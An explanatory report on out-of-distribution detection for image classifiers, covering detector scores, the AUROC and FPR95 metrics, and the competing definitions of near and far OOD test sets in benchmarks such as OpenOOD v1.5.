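# Near and far test sets for out-of-distribution detection: category overlap, image resolution and misleading scores

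## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model belongs to none of the categories the model learned in training. An image classifier learns a fixed list of categories from labelled examples and then assigns every picture to one of them, even a picture that fits none. A detector works alongside the classifier and decides whether the picture belongs to any of these categories. Pictures that do are in-distribution (ID), and the rest are OOD. The system can decline to classify an OOD picture or pass it to a person.

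CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. A classifier trained on these ten categories has no correct label for a photograph of a house number. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) report that their CIFAR-10 classifier gave a house number a confidence of 0.99, compared with 1.0 for a genuine CIFAR-10 image.

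That confidence comes from the softmax function. For each category $i$ the network computes a raw number, the logit $f_i$, and softmax turns the logits into shares: $p_i = e^{f_i} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$. The ten shares always add up to 1, and none is reserved for "none of these", so even a house number is assigned to the ten categories. One share is often close to 1, because the exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in the shares. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

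Errors like this are hard to catch because they don't look like errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the example of a medical model that confidently diagnoses a case it should have sent to a doctor. In their survey of the field, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) say a self-driving system should hand control back to the driver when it meets an object it never saw in training. Their milder example is a food classifier to which people upload selfies.

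### New categories and new appearances

Test images can differ from training images in two ways. Semantic shift is a change in which categories appear. Covariate shift is a change in how the images look (their style, source, quality or resolution) while the categories stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as independent axes. For a system trained only on daytime images without bicycles, a bicycle is a semantic shift and night-time is a covariate shift. The categories in a night-time image may all have appeared in training, but the system will probably perform worse on it.

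The house number differs from CIFAR-10 images in both category and appearance. Digits are not among the dataset's ten categories, and a tight close-up of a numeral looks unlike a photograph of a frog, regardless of subject. A detector could respond to either difference, and its score does not indicate which.

Researchers define "OOD" differently. Yang and colleagues centre the task on semantic shift because they hold that a model should not make predictions about categories it lacks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that compares some forty methods, also defines OOD by category. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which a dog of a breed missing from the training set can also count as OOD for a classifier of cats and dogs. The standard benchmarks are designed to test the narrower, category-based meaning.

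### How a detector scores an image

A detector computes one number for each image, the OOD score, and compares it with a threshold. Despite the name, a higher score in this report means a more familiar image, and the detector flags images that score below the threshold. Some papers use the opposite convention, in which a high score means "unknown".

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, which is the largest of the shares $p_i$. It can be high for an OOD image, as the 0.99 for a house number shows, but OOD images tend to get lower values than correctly classified ID images, and the detector relies on that tendency.

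*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which keeps the softmax score but makes two changes before computing it. ODIN divides the logits by a constant called the temperature (1,000 in one of the paper's settings) and shifts every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the top score. The shift tends to raise the score more for ID images than for OOD ones, which widens the gap between them.

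The energy score of Liu and colleagues is computed from the logits without converting them to softmax shares. In its basic form it is $\log \sum_j e^{f_j}$, the negative of the quantity they call energy. Logits of 10, 2 and 2 give the same softmax shares as logits of 5, −3 and −3, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but their energy scores are about 10 and about 5. The house number with a softmax score of 0.99 had an energy score of 7.11, and the CIFAR-10 image had one of 11.19, so a threshold between those values can separate the two images.

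All of these scores use the classifier's output. Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and Gram matrices instead use its internal features, the numbers each layer computes before the logits. These methods need a fit set, which is a set of ID examples (normally the training images) from which the detector learns what the features of ID images look like.

The Mahalanobis detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training category and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all categories. It gives an image with features $f$ the score $\max_c -(f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)$. This is minus the squared distance to the nearest category average, with extra weight on directions in which the training features hardly vary.

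Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compare a new image with individual training images instead of the averages. They store the features of every training image from the last layer before the logits, scaled to length 1. The score is minus the distance from the new image's features to the $k$-th closest stored features ($k = 50$ for CIFAR-10).

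Gram matrices measure how strongly each pair of feature channels in a layer is active together. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, Sastry and Oore (2019) record the smallest and largest value of each correlation, at every layer, for each training category. A new image's score drops for each value outside the range for the category the classifier assigned to it.

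The choice of layer affects what a detector can pick up, because texture, sharpness and noise show most directly in a network's early layers. Sastry and Oore point out that Gram matrices are a common way of encoding textures and patterns. Using only the final features, Lee and colleagues' detector caught 54.51% of house numbers while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images. When they added features from the earlier layers, it caught 91.45%. They also found that low-level features often did better than the final ones at telling CIFAR-10 apart from two other photo collections, TinyImageNet and LSUN, which suggests that the detector was not mainly noticing new kinds of object. Output-based detectors can also pick up texture, sharpness and noise, but only through their effect on the logits.

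### AUROC and FPR95

Results tables mostly report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. Random guessing gets an AUROC of 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. FPR95, for which lower is better, is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images.

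Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector gives ten images the following invented scores.

| Image | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | ID | 0.99 |
| Frog | ID | 0.97 |
| House number | OOD | 0.95 |
| Ship | ID | 0.93 |
| Horse | ID | 0.88 |
| Kitchen | OOD | 0.70 |
| Cat | ID | 0.60 |
| Brick wall | OOD | 0.55 |
| Teapot | OOD | 0.40 |
| Random noise | OOD | 0.20 |

Five ID and five OOD images make 25 pairs. The brick wall, the teapot and the noise each score below all five ID images, which gives 15 correctly ordered pairs. The kitchen scores below four ID images and the house number below two, so 21 of the 25 pairs are correctly ordered and the AUROC is 84%. For FPR95, accepting at least 95% of only five ID images means accepting all five, so the threshold has to drop to the cat's score of 0.60. The house number and the kitchen score above that, so two of the five OOD images are also accepted and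 the FPR95 is 40%.

If the cat image were blurry and scored 0.30, AUROC would fall to 19 out of 25, or 76%. FPR95 would double to 80%, because a threshold low enough to accept the cat would also accept the brick wall and the teapot. FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID images, whereas AUROC averages over all the pairs, so one can improve while the other gets worse. When Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax score with an energy score, using CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59% but AUROC fell slightly, from 91.89% to 90.96%.

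FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable, because some authors treat ID as the "positive" class and others, including Zhang and colleagues, treat OOD as positive. AUROC is the same either way, provided the scores change sign too, but FPR95 can differ. If the 95% refers to OOD images caught, the threshold in the table (with the cat back at 0.60) must be just above the house number's 0.95. The detector then wrongly rejects three of the five ID images, so FPR95 is 60% instead of 40%.

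A high AUROC also doesn't rule out bad individual mistakes. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, which is one of the easiest tests in the field. The AUROC was 97%, but the network still gave very high confidence to its predictions for some of the clothes.

### One dataset in, the others out

Both metrics depend on the OOD images used in the test as well as on the detector. Sun and colleagues report FPR95 for several detectors on the same CIFAR-10 network. The Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 9.24% of house-number images but 83.50% of the images in Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The baseline, maximum softmax probability, wrongly accepted 59.66% and 62.46% respectively. The Mahalanobis detector was therefore far better than the baseline on house numbers but clearly worse on Places365.

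The use of whole datasets in this role goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and repurposing existing datasets for it, when similar work often relied on low-quality or proprietary data. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, describes the now common practice of treating one entire dataset as ID and several others that share no category with it as OOD. The tester trains a classifier on the ID training images, scores the ID test images and those of an OOD dataset, and computes AUROC and FPR95 for the pair. Benchmarks often sort the OOD datasets into "near" and "far" by their similarity to the training data.

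A handful of datasets turn up again and again.

| Dataset | Contents | Image size in pixels | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 categories of animals and vehicles | 32×32 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 categories, including animals, plants and household objects | 32×32 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test |
| SVHN | Digits from Street View photographs of house numbers | 32×32 | 26,032 test |
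| TinyImageNet | 200 of ImageNet's categories | 64×64 | 10,000 test |
| LSUN | 10 types of scene, such as bedrooms, churches and bridges | Varies; much larger than 32×32 | 10,000 test |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 categories of animals, objects and more | Varies; classifiers commonly take 224×224 crops | 1.2 million training, 50,000 validation |

The recipe takes little work and anyone can repeat it. An alternative is to split a single dataset by category, for example by training on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and holding back the other four as unknowns. Researchers in the related field of open-set recognition often do this. It keeps the image source constant, but Zhang and colleagues object that it also makes the problem smaller and less realistic.

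A standard CIFAR-10 classifier takes 32×32 images, so TinyImageNet and LSUN images must lose most of their pixels before they can be used to test it. Liang and colleagues made two versions of each dataset, one by cropping a random 32×32 patch from each image and the other by shrinking the whole image. Hendrycks and Gimpel say only that they resized images when necessary.

A high AUROC shows that the detector recognises unfamiliar categories only if the ID and OOD datasets differ in category and nothing else. If the OOD dataset contains images of the training categories, the score penalises the detector for correctly accepting them. If the datasets also differ in pixel-level properties, such as sharpness or resizing artefacts, a detector can score well regardless of what the images show.

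## What "near" and "far" mean

Near-OOD images resemble the training data and far-OOD images do not. CIFAR-10 includes cats and dogs, so a leopard is near to it and an oak tree is far. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) use both examples in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They call the choice of an OOD test set subjective and want researchers to report how similar it is to the training data. They also think near cases matter more in practice, because a system that detects diseases will often be used on patients with unusual combinations of conditions but will rarely receive an image from a completely broken sensor.

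A leopard is similar to a cat in meaning and appearance, and a network easily confuses the two. Researchers have built benchmarks around each of these three kinds of resemblance, and a dataset can be near under one definition and far under another.

### Type of shift, content or difficulty

In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues separated near from far by type of shift. A near-OOD dataset differs from the ID data only in its categories (semantic shift). A far-OOD dataset also has an obvious covariate shift, so its images look different too. For MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, the near sets are notMNIST (letters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), which have a similar background style. The far sets are textures and ordinary photographs. Anyone who builds a benchmark this way has to choose near images that look like the training images.

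OpenOOD v1.5 (Zhang and colleagues) sorts the test sets for CIFAR by what the pictures show. CIFAR images show specific objects, so other pictures of objects are near, while digits, textures and scenes are far. Anyone can check this grouping by looking at the pictures, and it doesn't depend on which camera took them or which software shrank them.

For ImageNet-1K they instead grouped the datasets by how difficult each had proved in experiments, because they found it hard to define near and far by the meaning of the labels across 1,000 varied categories. Elsewhere in the paper they treat "near" and "far" as equivalent to "hard" and "easy". Researchers still use this split, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes it in the same terms.

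The change of rule moved some datasets. For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues had limited the far group to textures, handwritten digits and house numbers, which left out iNaturalist (photographs of species) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs). Zhang and colleagues put both in the far group. A later survey, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), lists both as near because of their semantic similarity to ImageNet. Two papers that report a near-OOD score for ImageNet may therefore have tested on different images.

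*FlowCon* (2024) reverses the OpenOOD definition of near-OOD. It treats CIFAR-10 as near-OOD for a CIFAR-100 classifier on the grounds that the appearance changes and the meaning does not. When CIFAR-10 is ID and CIFAR-100 is OOD, it treats the pairing as a mixture of near and far because the two datasets share classes. Both versions of OpenOOD count both pairings as near and as changes of category.

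### Appearance and meaning as separate axes

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue that "near" and "far" are not well defined because there is no model-independent measure of nearness. They propose asking separately whether an image looks like the training data and whether it has the same semantic content.

| | Looks like the training images | Looks different |
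|---|---|---|
| **Same categories** | In-distribution | "Shifted" |
| **New categories** | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |

Mukhoti and colleagues' near-OOD and far-OOD cells closely match the first OpenOOD definition. Their "shifted" cell contains images such as a sketch of a dog, for a classifier trained on photographs of dogs. They count such an image as a kind of OOD, but it is still ID under the category-based meaning of OOD.

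They then generate test images instead of collecting them. To measure visual similarity, they compare how strongly two images activate the layers of a pretrained network. To measure semantic difference, they use an ensemble of classifiers trained on the ID data and compute

$$H\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t\Big] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H[p_t],$$

where $p_t$ is the softmax output of classifier $t$, $T$ is the number of classifiers and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If each classifier confidently names a different category, the average prediction is spread out but the individual ones are not, so the result is large. To make near-OOD images, they train an image generator to keep the visual difference small and this disagreement large.

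Detectors that scored almost perfectly on the usual tests did worse on the generated images, and models that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the other. But disagreement within an ensemble is itself a common OOD score, so this measure of meaning also depends on particular models. A generated image can also score highly without showing anything a person could name.

### Distance in WordNet

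WordNet is a dictionary that links concepts in a hierarchy, so that an elephant is a kind of mammal and a mammal is a kind of animal. ImageNet takes its categories from it. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, used the hierarchy to build the Semantic Shift Benchmark. They took categories from ImageNet-21K, the larger database that contains ImageNet-1K, and left out the 1,000 training categories. For every remaining category $u$ they computed

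$$D(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{1000} d(u,k),$$

where $d(u,k)$ is the number of steps through the hierarchy from $u$ to training category $k$. They sorted the categories by $D$ and chose 1,000 for an "easy" set and 1,000 for a "hard" one. The hard set became one of the near-OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5, although some of its images do show training categories.

The maximum-logit detector, which uses the largest logit as its score, had an AUROC of 78.7% on the easy categories and 72.8% on the hard ones. In a separate test, increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown categories from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by about 0.6 points. The choice of categories therefore affected the AUROC much more than their number did.

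Adding up a new category's distances to all the training categories measures how close it is to the bulk of the training set. Suppose a classifier is trained on nine breeds of dog and one kind of teapot, sibling categories are two steps apart, and dogs are twelve steps from teapots. A tenth breed of dog gets a total of $9 \times 2 + 12 = 30$. A second kind of teapot gets $9 \times 12 + 2 = 110$, so it counts as much farther away, even though each is two steps from its closest training category. ImageNet-1K has a great many animals, so a total like this tends to count new animal categories as nearer.

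For birds, cars and aircraft, Vaze and colleagues used lists of visible features instead of WordNet. Each photograph in their bird dataset has labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They computed how often each attribute occurs in each species and called an unknown species hard if its frequencies were close to those of a training species. The maximum-logit detector's AUROC was 88.3% on the easy species and 79.3% on the medium and hard ones together. All the images come from one bird dataset, so a difference in image source cannot easily explain the gap.

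WordNet distance can also miss relations that matter in a photograph, such as the one between a bed and a bedroom, because path lengths depend mainly on "is a kind of" links. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier trained on the scene categories of Places365 on ImageNet. They argue that an ImageNet photograph labelled "bed" should not count as OOD, since it could also be labelled "bedroom" in Places365. They averaged three WordNet similarity measures and tried three thresholds, which moved 56, 90 or 140 ImageNet categories to the ID side. When they reviewed the categories by hand and also counted objects typical of a known scene as ID, the number rose to 356.

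The choice of split also changed which detector performed best. A detector that trains a separate classifier on the network's features had the highest AUROC on all three WordNet versions. At the threshold that moved 56 categories, it scored 70.93%, against 68.91% for the maximum logit. The maximum logit generally did better on the hand-labelled versions.

### Confusion log probability

Winkens and colleagues measure nearness by how often a classifier mixes up the ID and OOD categories. They train several classifiers on both sets of categories together, with correct labels for all the images. They then show these classifiers new images from an OOD category and add up the probability that goes to the ID categories. The confusion log probability is

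$$\mathrm{CLP} = \log\Big(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} \bar{p}_k(x)\Big),$$

where $D$ is the set of OOD images, $C_{\text{in}}$ is the set of ID categories and $\bar{p}_k(x)$ is the classifiers' average probability that image $x$ belongs to category $k$. If leopards gave the CIFAR-10 categories 10% of the probability on average, their CLP would be about −2.3. If oak trees gave them 0.1%, theirs would be about −6.9. (Both percentages are invented.) Values closer to zero mean nearer.

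Winkens and colleagues computed this for each CIFAR-100 category separately, with CIFAR-10 as ID, and compared it with the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector. Their training method improved detection across the whole range, most of all for the nearest categories. The breakdown also shows that a single "near" or "far" label is coarse for a whole dataset. Benchmarks usually list CIFAR-100 as near to CIFAR-10, but it contains oranges and oak trees as well as leopards.

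The classifiers used to compute the CLP have seen labelled examples of the OOD categories, so the measure doesn't depend on the failures of an OOD detector. It still depends on a model, though, and cannot distinguish differences in meaning from differences in appearance. Classifiers trained on both frogs and house numbers could tell them apart by shape, colour or sharpness, and the CLP would be low whichever they used.

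### Grading images instead of dividing them

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, doubt that there is a sharp boundary between ID and OOD. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one by one, and no single grain marks the point where it stops being a heap. Similarly, they argue, nobody can say exactly how different an image must be before it is OOD. One of their examples is the label "African bush elephant", which counts as new for a classifier trained on "African elephant". Another is a photograph labelled "athlete" that shows the athlete in a T-shirt, when "T-shirt" is a training category.

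Other researchers have added more groups. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for locating objects in images, has near, far and "farther" sets, and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds "extreme-OOD". Long and colleagues instead measure how far each image has shifted in meaning and in appearance in their benchmark, IS-OOD (for "incremental shift").

The method relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into lists of numbers (feature vectors), with each image close to its caption. Captions are easy to edit, so Long and colleagues write three versions of each: a standard caption, one with a different object and one with a different style. They then learn a matrix $W$ that rotates the feature vectors without losing information. After the rotation, the first half of the vector (the semantic half) should change little when only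 the style changes, and the second half (the covariate half) should change little when only the object changes. They apply the same rotation to image features to split them into the same two halves.

The semantic shift of a test image $x$ is its distance from the closest training image, using only the semantic half:

$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{x' \in \text{ID}} \mathrm{dist}(x_{\text{sem}}, x'_{\text{sem}}).$$

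They compute the covariate shift the same way from the other half. In practice they use the tenth-closest training image because a single closest match is noisy. They then divide each kind of shift into eight levels, which sorts the 11.6 million images of ImageNet-21K into a grid of 64 cells.

To check the separation, they used each half alone to classify ImageNet-1K images. Accuracy was 67.49% with the semantic half, close to the 70.11% with the full CLIP features, and 7.31% with the covariate half. So most of the category information ended up in the semantic half.

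Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on the grid, all with a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K. For most of them, AUROC was nearly 40 points higher at the largest semantic shift than at the smallest. The nearest-neighbour detector gained 6.64 points per semantic level and the maximum softmax probability gained 5.59. GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, gained only 1.27 points per level, and RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the network's features, gained only 0.79. Long and colleagues suspect that these two rely on low-level features that CLIP does not capture.

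Changes in appearance had a smaller effect and usually made detection worse. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell by about 2 points per covariate level. ImageNet-21K has few drastic changes of style, however, so Long and colleagues also generated images in 51 styles, including stained glass and papercut. Many detectors did better on these images as the style became stranger. The Mahalanobis detector gained 2.91 points per covariate level, slightly more than the 2.71 it gained per semantic level. Their explanation is that a moderate change of style makes the content harder to recognise, while an extreme one is enough to make the image look unfamiliar.

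The grid avoids the argument about where OOD begins, but it depends on CLIP to assess the images. Long and colleagues assume that CLIP was trained on enough data to assess every image fairly, and they admit that its text and image features do not align perfectly. If CLIP misses some low-level features, an image with a low covariate level may still contain low-level cues.

### Adjacent OOD

The Semantic Shift Benchmark's bird species share most of their features. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, define a test around this kind of overlap and call it adjacent OOD. They hold back a random 25% of a dataset's categories as OOD and train on the rest. In a dataset of facial expressions, the ID and OOD images may show the same face with different expressions. The detector then can't use the face, lighting or photographic style to separate them,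 only the expression.

They argue that few real systems can rule out such cases. A collection of medical images made today contains no diseases that have not yet appeared, and a new disease may look much like a known one.

They were mainly interested in detectors that learn without category labels. They compared several of these with the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier trained on labels. One of the label-free detectors used nearest neighbours on features from SimCLR, a method that learns to recognise altered copies of the same image.

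| Dataset | Maximum softmax, with labels (AUROC) | SimCLR with nearest neighbours, no labels (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 70.8% | 52.0% |
| Car models | 69.2% | 52.5% |
| Dishes of food | 78.8% | 61.1% |

The unlabelled detector was barely better than chance on faces and cars. Detectors based on SimCLR did well on far-OOD tests, so those tests had not revealed the problem. A random split alone does not make a test adjacent, though. In the same study, SimCLR did reasonably well on random splits of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, probably because those categories look less alike.

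### Three hard cases

A test set for MNIST can be near by one definition and far by another. notMNIST contains the letters A to J in computer fonts. Letters are close to digits in content, and the plain backgrounds match, but print doesn't look like handwriting, so the shift isn't purely semantic. A plain capital I can be the same vertical stroke as a handwritten 1, and then no detector could tell them apart. Fashion-MNIST is near to MNIST by type of shift, because both consist of small grey images on a black background. It should be far by content, if digits are far from the objects in CIFAR-10. It is also far by difficulty, since Mukhoti and colleagues list this pairing among the benchmarks on which the best detectors already score almost perfectly.

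TinyImageNet is hard to classify under the definition by type of shift. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of small images, so each is a fairly clean near-OOD set for the other. TinyImageNet comes from ImageNet, and testers have to shrink its images to CIFAR's size. Both versions of OpenOOD still list it as near-OOD for CIFAR. This fits the definition by content, because TinyImageNet shows specific objects. Under the definition by type of shift, it counts as near only if the difference in source and processing is not "obvious". A person may well not notice that difference, but Lee and colleagues' results with low-level features suggest that a network can detect it.

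Definitions of OOD differ on whether a new kind of animal counts when it belongs to a category the classifier already has. Suppose a classifier's only categories are "cat" and "dog", and its training images include no poodles. Under Valdenegro-Toro's broader definition, a poodle image is OOD. He defines near and far by distance in the network's features, so the image could be either, depending on the network. Under the category-based definition, the poodle is a dog, and the detector should accept it. If the classifier's categories are breeds, as many of ImageNet-1K's are, an unlisted breed is a new category and therefore OOD, though very near.

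The African bush elephant is a harder case because its label is more specific than "African elephant". A benchmark that only compares names treats it as a new category. Path length in WordNet counts the steps between two categories but ignores whether one contains the other, so it places the bush elephant near "African elephant" rather than inside it. IS-OOD gives such images a low semantic shift but does not settle whether they belong to a new category.

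### The case against sorting by difficulty

If "near" means "hard to detect", then near-OOD images are harder to detect by definition. Zhang and colleagues report that near-OOD detection is still the harder task, and illustrate this with results from ImageNet-1K. But they had formed the ImageNet-1K groups by difficulty, so those results can't show that similarity makes detection harder. The CIFAR-100 results can test this because the datasets were grouped by content, and there the maximum softmax probability did better on the near group, with an AUROC of 80.27% compared with 77.76% on the far group.

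Difficulty also depends on the detector. On ImageNet-200, a smaller benchmark with the same OOD datasets as ImageNet-1K, RankFeat had an AUROC of 56.92% on the near group and 38.22% on the far group. If Zhang and colleagues had judged difficulty by RankFeat alone, they would have swapped the two groups. Long and colleagues raise a related objection to another benchmark, which sorts ImageNet-21K by difficulty. The models that estimate difficulty have learned only from the ID data, so their estimates aren't guaranteed to be accurate for unfamiliar images.

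"Hard" and "easy" would be more accurate names for the near and far groups, but grouping datasets by difficulty has practical advantages. ImageNet-1K covers so many animals, tools, vehicles and foods that almost any photograph resembles something in it, so a far group based on meaning would be hard to fill with ordinary photographs. Separate groups also prevent high scores on easy datasets from hiding failures on hard ones. Using detectors' results to define the groups is circular, but this does little damage when two detectors are tested on the same images, because the test can still show which does better. The circularity matters more for a detector that works in a new way. The near group collects images that older detectors missed, so the new detector may look good only because it makes mistakes on different images.

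### The case against sorting by type of shift

Under the first OpenOOD definition, far-OOD images differ from the training data in both category and style, which makes far-OOD scores hard to interpret. A detector that responds only to category and one that responds only to style could both reach a far-OOD AUROC of 99%. Only the first would flag a near-OOD image whose style matches the training data, and only the second would flag a sketch of a familiar animal. Real detectors can respond to both differences, as the Mahalanobis detector did on the generated images in IS-OOD.

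Yang and colleagues mention this complaint about early benchmarks and reply that recent work focuses more on near-OOD tests. Their definition helps, because a near-OOD set that matches the training data in style rules out style as an explanation. If a detector does well on far-OOD images and badly on near-OOD ones, style is an obvious possible reason, although the far categories may also be less similar in meaning to the training categories.

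Far-OOD tests are also worth keeping, because a detector that misses images unlike the training data in both content and style has a serious fault, even if catching them proves little. Such images are also common. In the IS-OOD grid, the cell with the largest shift in both meaning and appearance holds 38,703 images. The cell with the largest shift in meaning and the smallest in appearance holds 898, and the cell with the smallest shift in meaning and the largest in appearance is empty. A benchmark that allowed only changes of meaning would leave out many unfamiliar images.

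The defence depends on near-OOD sets matching the training data in style. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come close when each serves as the near-OOD set for the other. TinyImageNet does not, but the usual near-OOD score averages its result with that of the other CIFAR dataset.

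## Which datasets serve as near and far, and how scores differ between them

OpenOOD v1.5 has four standard benchmarks, each with one ID dataset and a fixed list of near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Researchers were still using them in 2026. Zhang and colleagues excluded some images from the OOD sets because those images showed ID categories.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Images removed for overlap |
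|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,203 from TinyImageNet, 1,305 from Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,305 from Places365; version 1 also removed 2,502 from TinyImageNet |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None by OpenOOD |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None by OpenOOD |

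SSB-hard is the hard part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and has 49,000 images from 980 categories. NINCO has 5,879 images, and its makers checked each one by hand to exclude ImageNet-1K's categories. Textures contains pictures of surface patterns. ImageNet-200 is a 200-category subset of ImageNet-1K for researchers with less computing power.

### Separate images for choosing settings

Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as ODIN's temperature. Several early papers, including the one that introduced ODIN, tuned these settings on the test images. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, measured how much this can help. With CIFAR-100 as ID and SVHN as OOD, ODIN had an AUROC of 81.2% at fixed settings, barely above the 80.7% of the maximum softmax probability (MSP). When they chose the temperature and pixel shift that worked best on SVHN from a range of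 values, ODIN's AUROC rose to 96.2%. A real system can't be tuned this way because the unknown images aren't available in advance.

Zhang and colleagues set aside validation images for this purpose. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these are 1,000 ID test images and 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 categories that are not in the OOD test sets. For ImageNet-1K, they are 5,000 of the 50,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. Researchers who train their own network also use the validation images to choose which saved version to test.

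This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the OOD validation images come from the same collection as one of the test sets, either TinyImageNet or OpenImage-O. A setting that happens to suit the look of shrunken TinyImageNet images would still improve test scores.

### What changed from the first version

For ImageNet-1K, version 1.5 moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far group and dropped MNIST and SVHN, two of the far sets that Yang and colleagues had used. Testers must enlarge images from these two sets seven or eight times to fit a typical ImageNet classifier. SSB-hard and NINCO replaced the remaining near sets, ImageNet-O and a second collection of species photographs. In the CIFAR benchmarks, SVHN replaced Fashion-MNIST.

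After these changes, a detector called ViM fell behind MSP on the near sets for ImageNet-1K. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary. On the 2022 near sets, ViM had an AUROC of 79.9% and MSP had 69.3%. On the 2023 near sets, ViM had 72.1% and MSP had 76.0%. Both versions of the benchmark used a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, so the change of test sets is the most likely cause.

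The Mahalanobis detector's far-OOD score fell from 94.0% to 74.3%. In the 2023 results, the detector still scored 89.8% on Textures, which is in both versions, but only 63.7% on iNaturalist and 69.3% on OpenImage-O.

### Near and far scores in 2023

The table gives AUROC in per cent for seven detectors on OpenOOD v1.5, with the near score first and the far score second. ReAct caps unusually large feature values. ASH removes many feature values and rescales the rest. Both then usually compute an energy score. The scores come from Zhang and colleagues, except for MSP's CIFAR-10 entry, which comes from *AOE* (2026), a paper that tests a new training method on the same benchmark.

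| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
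| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 80.8 / 80.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

On ImageNet-1K, every detector in the table does better on the far group, as one would expect of groups formed by difficulty. The gap ranges from 9 points for MSP to nearly 21 for ViM.

No detector is best everywhere. ASH has the best scores in the table on both ImageNet-1K groups, but on CIFAR-10 it is about 12 points below MSP. Nearest neighbours has the best near score on CIFAR-10 and one of the worst on ImageNet-1K.

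MSP beats ViM by 3.9 points on the near group for ImageNet-1K and loses to it by 7.5 points on the far group. The separate datasets show where each lead comes from. (The near score is a plain average of two datasets, so the NINCO values follow from the other figures.)

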